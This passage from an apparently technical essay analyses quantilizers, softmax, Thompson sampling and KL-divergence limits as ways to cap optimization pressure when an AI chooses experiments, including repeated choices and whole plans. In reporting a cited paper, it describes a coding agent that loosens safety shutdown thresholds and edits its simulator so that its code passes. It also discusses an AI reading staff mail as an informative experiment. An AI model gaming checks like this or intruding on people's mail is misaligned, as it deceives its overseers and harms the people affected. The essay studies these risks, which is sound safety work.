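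These gains depend on good settings. Barlas and colleagues used learning rates of 1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.4 on the four problems. They chose 0.2 for the drug study because, in one scenario, each measurement had a 50% chance of being an outlier. A real experimenter might not know that. With that rate, simple tempering of the likelihood made predictions worse as more data came in. Abdulsamad and colleagues likewise leave open how to adjust $\alpha$ as data accumulate.

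### When random designs do better

Random designs lost all ten comparisons in the table above, but they win easily when the truth is $y=x^2$ and the experimenter fits a line. The results differ because the model is wrong about different things. In the regression problem of Abdulsamad and colleagues, the average result lies on a straight line and only the noise differs from the model, so measuring at the ends is still a good way to learn the line. When the relationship curves, the optimized design avoids measuring where the model fails.

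Which design is better also depends on the amount of data. Suppose the true relationship is a line plus a slight curve, $0.2x^2$, and each measurement has noise of standard deviation 1. The optimized design, which measures only at the ends, reduces the error from noise but adds an error from the curve that more data does not remove. By a rough calculation, it predicts better across the whole range up to about 40 measurements, and the random design predicts better after that. With half the curvature, the switch comes at about 150 measurements. An experimenter who can take only a small number of measurements may therefore be right to optimize with a slightly wrong model.

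Random choice also has to use the right distribution. In the analysis by Sloman and colleagues, random sampling means sampling from the cases the experimenter wants to predict, which is why it leads to the best-fitting version of a wrong model. A quantilizer's base distribution may not match those cases. If it reflects careful people who usually measure at the two ends, sampling from it repeats the mistake.

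The tests by Barlas and colleagues are less favorable to random designs. In the drug study with a wrong model, designs chosen by the Gibbs score led to better predictions than random designs, even when both used the same robust analysis. In that study, a rival method that tries to keep the data representative had much larger errors than the others. These few simulations cover only some of the ways a model can be wrong, so they don't show which rule would work best most often in practice.

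### From poor data to harm

The designs in these studies are choices such as where to put a sensor, when to take a measurement or how to divide people into groups, and a bad choice only makes the results less accurate. We can conclude that hard selection would also cause harm only if we also assume that harmful experiments score high.

Large errors in the model could make this premise true. In the example of the 1,000 designs, if the 100 with unreliable estimates are also the ones that careful people avoid as dangerous, the maximizer picks a dangerous design about 97% of the time, even though those designs are less informative. A model could plausibly be less accurate about experiments that people rarely run, because it has less data on them. However, none of these studies tests that, and a maximizer would avoid such experiments if the model consistently underestimated their value.

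A correct model doesn't remove the danger either. Reading the staff's mail settles which system they need, so its high score is accurate. With $\alpha=0.5$, the robust score increases the mail's lead over the trial from 0.469 bits to 0.678. The trial's gain falls to 0.322 bits, but the mail's stays at 1 bit because the worst case cannot include errors in a source that the model treats as certain.

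## Which random choice rules limit the pressure, in one choice and over many

Quantilizing makes a choice milder by adding chance to it, but a random rule limits the pressure only if it caps how far each option's probability can rise above its base probability. For example, an AI that picks one of the three office experiments with equal probability reads the staff's mail a third of the time. Careful staff read it 1% of the time, so this rule has a selection factor of about 33, more than three times the limit of 10 for a quantilizer with $q=0.1$.

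### What a maximizer gains from randomness

A maximizer gains nothing. Write $v(x)$ for the score of experiment $x$ and $\pi(x)$ for the probability of choosing it. The expected score of a random rule is an average of the scores, and an average can't exceed the largest of them:

$$\sum_x \pi(x)\,v(x)\;\le\;\max_x v(x).$$

In the office, flipping a coin between the trial and the mail has an expected score of 0.45, while always reading the mail scores 0.5. Icard's *Why Be Random?* gives the example of a driver at a stop sign on an empty road, who would save time by driving through but might get a fine. On the usual Bayesian view, the driver may decide by a coin flip only if the two options look equally attractive. A maximizer therefore has no reason to add randomness to its choices, so designers who want randomness have to build it in.

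Randomness can pay off when an adversary, or a harm that nobody can locate, might be waiting at whichever option a predictable rule would take. Suppose ordinary practice does an average unmodelled harm of $k$. In Taylor's worst case, a rule can then guarantee an expected payoff of only

$$\sum_x \pi(x)\,v(x)-k\,\max_x s(x).$$

In the earlier list, 1,000 experiments are equally likely in ordinary practice, and their scores are spread evenly from 0 to 0.5. If $k=0.0025$, the maximizer's guarantee is 0.5 − 2.5 = −2, while a quantilizer with $q=0.1$ has a guarantee of 0.475 − 0.025 = 0.45. An agent that cares about this guarantee therefore does better by randomizing. The earlier game against nature did not give this reason to randomize, because nature's budget there was an average over the experimenter's own choices, not over ordinary practice.

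Scientists seem to randomize for a similar reason. Banerjee, Chassang and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Experimenters*, model an experimenter who weighs expected performance against a guarantee that holds even if the experimenter's beliefs are wrong. In their model, randomizing is optimal when the sample is large and the experimenter cares a lot about the guarantee. They also study rerandomization, in which researchers draw a new random assignment of people to groups if the first is badly balanced. They find that the guarantee weakens only very slowly as the number of redraws grows, and that it is safer to aim for a fixed quantile of balance than for an absolute level.

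### Nine rules for a thousand experiments

The table compares nine rules on the list of 1,000 experiments. Its last column shows what happens if a middling experiment, with a true score of 0.25, wrongly gets a score of 1. The figures are calculated here from the rules' definitions.

| Choice rule | Largest selection factor | Expected score | Chance of picking the misscored experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
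| Random choice | 1 | 0.25 | 0.1% |
| Sampling in proportion to score | 2 | 0.333 | 0.4% |
| Random choice among scores of at least 80% of the top score | 5 | 0.45 | 100% |
| Softmax, inverse temperature 20 | About 10 | 0.45 | 99.5% |
| Best of ten random draws | About 10 | 0.455 | 1% |
| Quantilizer, $q=0.1$ | 10 | 0.475 | 1% |
| Best experiment 90% of the time, otherwise random | About 900 | 0.475 | 90% |
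| Thompson sampling | Up to 1,000 | Depends on beliefs | Up to 100% |
| Maximizer | 1,000 | 0.5 | 100% |

The quantilizer and the rule that takes the best experiment 90% of the time have the same expected score, but their largest selection factors differ by a factor of 90 because the second rule runs one experiment almost every time, while the quantilizer spreads its choice over a hundred good ones. If the top experiment has a hidden harm of 100, the expected harm is 90 under the second rule and 1 under the quantilizer. The second rule's occasional random choices make it explore a little more, but they hardly reduce the pressure toward the top.

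In Thompson sampling, the AI draws one hypothesis about the world at random, according to how probable it thinks each one is, and runs the experiment that would be best if that hypothesis were true. So each experiment's chance of selection equals the AI's probability that it is best. If the AI thinks every experiment is equally likely to be best, every selection factor is 1. If it is 95% sure that reading the mail is best, it reads the mail 95% of the time, and the selection factor for reading the mail is 95. As the AI learns, it usually becomes surer which experiment is best, so the rule becomes more like a maximizer.

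Softmax gives higher-scoring options exponentially more weight. Its inverse temperature $\lambda$ sets how strongly the score counts:

$$\pi_\lambda(x)=\frac{b(x)\,e^{\lambda v(x)}}{\sum_{x'}b(x')\,e^{\lambda v(x')}}.$$

With $\lambda=20$ and correct scores, softmax has nearly the same largest selection factor as the quantilizer. But wrongly raising one experiment's score from 0.25 to 1 multiplies its weight by $e^{15}$, or about 3.3 million, so softmax picks it almost every time. The quantilizer uses only the order of the scores, so it picks the misscored experiment 1% of the time, whether the wrong score is 0.6 or 6 million.

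Softmax is also sensitive to the stakes. In the office, with $\lambda=20$, the AI reads the mail 8.6% of the time. That rises to 41% if the right installation is worth twice as much, and to practically every time if it is worth ten times as much. Many versions of softmax leave out the base distribution $b$. Without it, the AI reads the mail 88% of the time even at the original stakes.

Sampling in proportion to score does better, but it has no fixed limit either. Each experiment's selection factor is its score divided by the average score, so a wrong score of 100 instead of 1 would raise the chance of picking that experiment from 0.4% to 29%. Designers can prevent this if they know the highest score possible. In the office, software could cap every estimate at the expected value of perfect information. On the list of 1,000, capping the wrong score at 0.5 would make softmax pick the misscored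 experiment about 1% of the time again.

The 80% rule fails because a single wrong score can move its cutoff. Here the wrong score raises the top score to 1 and the cutoff to 0.8, so no other experiment qualifies. A quantilizer also has a cutoff, but a tenth of ordinary practice is always above it. Taking the best of ten random draws gives similar protection, because an experiment must be drawn before it can be chosen. With $N$ draws from the base distribution, no selection factor can exceed $N$.

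This also means a quantilizer must keep the first experiment it draws. If the AI may draw up to ten experiments and run the best one, the limit on its selection factors rises from 10 to 100.

### Limits on average divergence

Developers often limit optimization by limiting a system's KL divergence from a base distribution, which is an average over the options it picks:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,b)=\sum_x \pi(x)\ln s(x).$$

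If no selection factor exceeds $1/q$, the divergence can't exceed $\ln(1/q)$, which is about 2.3 nats for $q=0.1$. But a small divergence doesn't guarantee that every factor is small, because a few very large factors can add little to the divergence if the rule rarely picks those options.

Suppose a rule may choose experiments with any probabilities whose divergence from ordinary practice is at most 2.3 nats. It can choose an experiment with a base probability of 1 in 1,000 up to 43% of the time, about 430 times the base probability. It can instead choose an experiment with a base probability of 1 in a million up to 20% of the time, about 200,000 times the base probability. A quantilizer with the same divergence would choose the first experiment at most 1% of the time and the second at most 0.001%. If hidden harm is concentrated on the rare experiment, the limit on average divergence gives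 little protection.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that when scores are heavy-tailed, a rule can reach any average score, however high, with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. Scores are heavy-tailed when the probability of very high scores falls more slowly than any exponential curve. The paper is about training language models with human feedback, which commonly includes a penalty for KL divergence.

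The proof moves a little probability to extremely high scores. Suppose the chance that an ordinary option scores above $t$ is $1/t^2$, which makes the average score 2. A rule raises that chance to $10/t$ and otherwise follows ordinary practice.

| Cutoff $t$ | Ordinary chance of a higher score | Chance under the rule | Selection factor | Divergence in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 1,000 | 0.6 |
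| 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 0.1% | 100,000 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 0.001% | 10 million | 0.00015 |

In every row, the average score rises from 2 to about 22, but this gain is not real if the extreme scores are errors. Going down the table, the rule's divergence from ordinary practice shrinks while its selection factor grows.

Kwa and colleagues show that when scores are light-tailed, limiting the divergence limits the average score, and the possible gain shrinks to zero as the divergence does. The value of information has an upper bound, so exact scores can't grow without limit, but estimates from rough simulations can have errors much larger than the true values.

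They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, which score a language model's answers. The scores mostly looked light-tailed. In a search for token sequences with unusually high scores, even the best sequence, used 1% of the time, would have required more than 13 nats and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. These results are reassuring about those models, but estimates of an experiment's value come from a different process and could have heavier tails.

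A limit on selection factors has its own weakness when errors are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues also study random choice among all options that score above a cutoff, which is how a quantilizer chooses. If each score is the true value plus an independent error with a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value of the chosen options falls back to that of ordinary practice as the cutoff rises, because almost every very high score comes from a large error. So a quantilizer with a tiny $q$ may reduce safety without raising the average true value.

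If errors depend on the true value, the result can be worse than ordinary practice. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) analyzes a case where large errors tend to occur on options of low true value. Copying ordinary practice gets an average true value of 1. As the cutoff score rises, the average among options above it falls toward 0, the worst possible value, and it falls faster when the errors have lighter tails. The paper's formulas imply that a quantilizer's average true value is roughly $q$ when $q$ is very small, however heavy the tail is. With $q=0.0001$, it would get about 0.0001 instead of 1.

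### How much pressure is safe

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a more general argument for limits on optimization. It studies agents that maximize a fixed reward for outcomes when that reward only approximates what the designers want. Under its conditions, random or simple behavior is safe, and catastrophe happens because the agent is competent. For example, an untrained robot falls over, but a very capable one with the wrong goal rearranges the world. In a more realistic example, an energy company scores a coding agent on power outages and simulation tests. The agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger shutdowns, then edits the simulator so that its code still passes.

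Their first theorem sets a minimum on how many bits about the designers' preferences a safe reward must contain:

$$\text{bits}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{p}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(\varepsilon)\big).$$

$\mathrm{Bern}(v)$ is a yes-or-no event with probability $v$, and the divergence is in bits. $V^\dagger$ is the lowest acceptable value, and $\varepsilon$ is a small number based on how well an agent does by maximizing an unrelated reward. $p$ is the chance that a capable agent could, if it tried, bring about the outcome that is easiest to reach on average. A small $p$ makes the requirement large, because the reward then has to identify many safe outcomes before one of them is likely to be reachable.

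Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement would be prohibitive in practice, but its size depends heavily on the parameters. With $p$ at one in a million, $V^\dagger=0.5$ and $\varepsilon=0.001$, the minimum is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is easy to supply. The requirement would be prohibitive only if $\varepsilon$ or $p$ were far smaller. The theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the others. A second version of the theorem lets the agent generalize perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not between groups.

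As a remedy, they propose penalizing the agent's KL divergence from a safe base distribution. They prove that the best rule under this penalty is softmax, and they call $\lambda$ the optimization pressure. Another theorem, "Goldilocks' Law", shows that even a reward with very little information about the designers' preferences can improve on the base distribution if $\lambda$ is set correctly.

The theorem proves that a suitable reward and a suitable $\lambda$ exist, but not that a reward the designers already have will work, or how to find the right $\lambda$. The proof uses a faint copy of the true reward plus independent noise, so slightly favoring higher scores also slightly favors better outcomes. If harm is concentrated among the top-scoring options, favoring higher scores can lead to worse outcomes instead. In the earlier example where the top-scoring experiment was the harmful one,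 softmax does worse than copying ordinary practice for every positive $\lambda$, because it raises the probability of the top option more than that of the good ones. A quantilizer with $q=0.5$ does better than copying ordinary practice.

Marklund and colleagues interpret divergence penalties and early stopping as limits on how much an agent learns about its environment. Experiments get around such limits, because a system that chooses them well quickly learns whatever its training left out. Another remedy they suggest is to let the agent keep learning what the designers want, partly by asking about outcomes it is unsure of. But asking a question is also an experiment, so the agent still needs a rule for choosing its questions.

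### A hundred choices in a row

An AI that investigates anything complicated will choose many experiments, and according to MIRI, Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose an experiment has a base probability of 0.1%. A quantilizer with $q=0.1$ picks it at most 1% of the time. Over 100 choices, sampling from the base distribution picks it at least once with probability $1-0.999^{100}$, or 9.5%, while the quantilizer's probability can reach $1-0.99^{100}$, or 63%.

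If harms add up and one choice doesn't affect the next, the expected total is still at most ten times the ordinary total. But the ordinary total grows with the number of choices, so staying within a fixed limit on total expected harm requires a larger $q$. In the earlier example, designers who would accept an expected harm of 0.05 when ordinary practice does 0.001 could set $q=0.02$ for one choice. With the same limit for ten choices in total, they need $q=0.2$. For 50 choices they need $q=1$, which is plain copying, and beyond 50 even copying would exceed their limit.

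Combinations of experiments are more dangerous than repeated single ones. Suppose three staff surveys are each anonymous and harmless, but anyone with all three sets of results can work out who gave which answers. Careful people would choose each survey 1% of the time, independently, so they would run all three one time in a million. If an AI quantilizes each choice with $q=0.1$, it can pick each survey up to 10% of the time and run all three up to one time in a thousand.

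Each choice stayed within its limit of 10, but the limits multiplied. Over $n$ choices, the selection factor of a particular sequence can reach

$$\left(\frac{1}{q}\right)^n.$$

This is 1,000 for three choices and 10 billion for ten. The guarantee for a single choice doesn't reveal the harm here, because the harm comes from the surveys together. All three surveys could also score well for the same reason they are harmful together, since data that identify people tend to be informative.

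### Quantilizing whole plans

Designers can instead treat each complete plan as one option. The AI ranks plans by total score and draws one at random from the best tenth of ordinary plans. No plan then has a selection factor above 10, so the AI runs the three surveys in sequence at most one time in 100,000.

Safer sequences have lower scores. In the next table, every choice is again among the 1,000 experiments, the scores add up, and ordinary practice makes each choice independently. The last column shows the best score an AI can get by quantilizing each choice separately while keeping the factor for every sequence at or below 10. Copying ordinary practice scores 0.25 per choice.

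| Number of choices | Each choice at $q=0.1$ | Largest factor for a sequence at $q=0.1$ per choice | Whole plans at $q=0.1$ | Separate choices, sequence factor at most 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.475 | 10 | 0.475 | 0.475 |
| 3 | 0.475 | 1,000 | 0.395 | 0.384 |
| 10 | 0.475 | 10 billion | 0.330 | 0.301 |
| 100 | 0.475 | $10^{100}$ | 0.275 | 0.256 |

With 100 choices, quantilizing whole plans gives only about a ninth of the improvement from quantilizing each choice separately. Ordinary plans of 100 experiments mix good choices with bad ones, so even the best tenth are only a little better than average. A plan in which every experiment comes from the top tenth has a base probability of $10^{-100}$, so an AI with a selection limit of 10 will practically never run it. The last column is lower still because keeping 100 separate choices within a combined factor of 10 requires $q=0.977$ for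 each, which means the AI discards only the worst 2.3% of ordinary experiments.

Whole plans are also harder to search. There are a billion ways to choose three experiments in order from a list of 1,000, and a fixed order ignores what the AI learns along the way. If each experiment has two possible results and the next choice may depend on them, a complete plan contains seven choices, one for each situation that could arise, and there are $10^{21}$ such plans. The AI can sample plans from ordinary practice instead of listing them all, as it can with single experiments, but it has to keep to the plan it draws, because drawing a new one after each result would multiply the selection factors again.

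There can also be too little data. In his tests, Carey treated an entire way of playing a game as one option. This avoids multiplying the limits, but it left only a few recordings to learn from when $q$ was 0.01.

For some events, quantilizing whole plans gives a weaker guarantee than quantilizing each choice separately. An experiment that ordinary practice picks 0.1% of the time has a 9.5% chance of being run at least once in 100 choices. A tenfold limit on whole plans allows that chance to rise to 95%, while the same limit on each choice allows only 63%. Reaching 95% would require plans with that experiment to make up nearly all of the best tenth, which is unlikely because the other 99 choices also affect a plan's total score. Even if the experiment has the top score on the list of 1,000, quantilizing whole plans raises the chance of running it at least once to only about 13%.

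A compromise is to quantilize short blocks of experiments. With blocks of three, the average score in the example is 0.395, compared with 0.275 for a single plan of 100 choices. If the three surveys fall within one block, the AI still runs them in sequence at most one time in 100,000. If they fall across two blocks, the limit weakens to one in 10,000, which is still ten times stricter than the limit from quantilizing each choice separately. Designers would therefore need some idea of which experiments could be harmful together, so they can put them in the same block.
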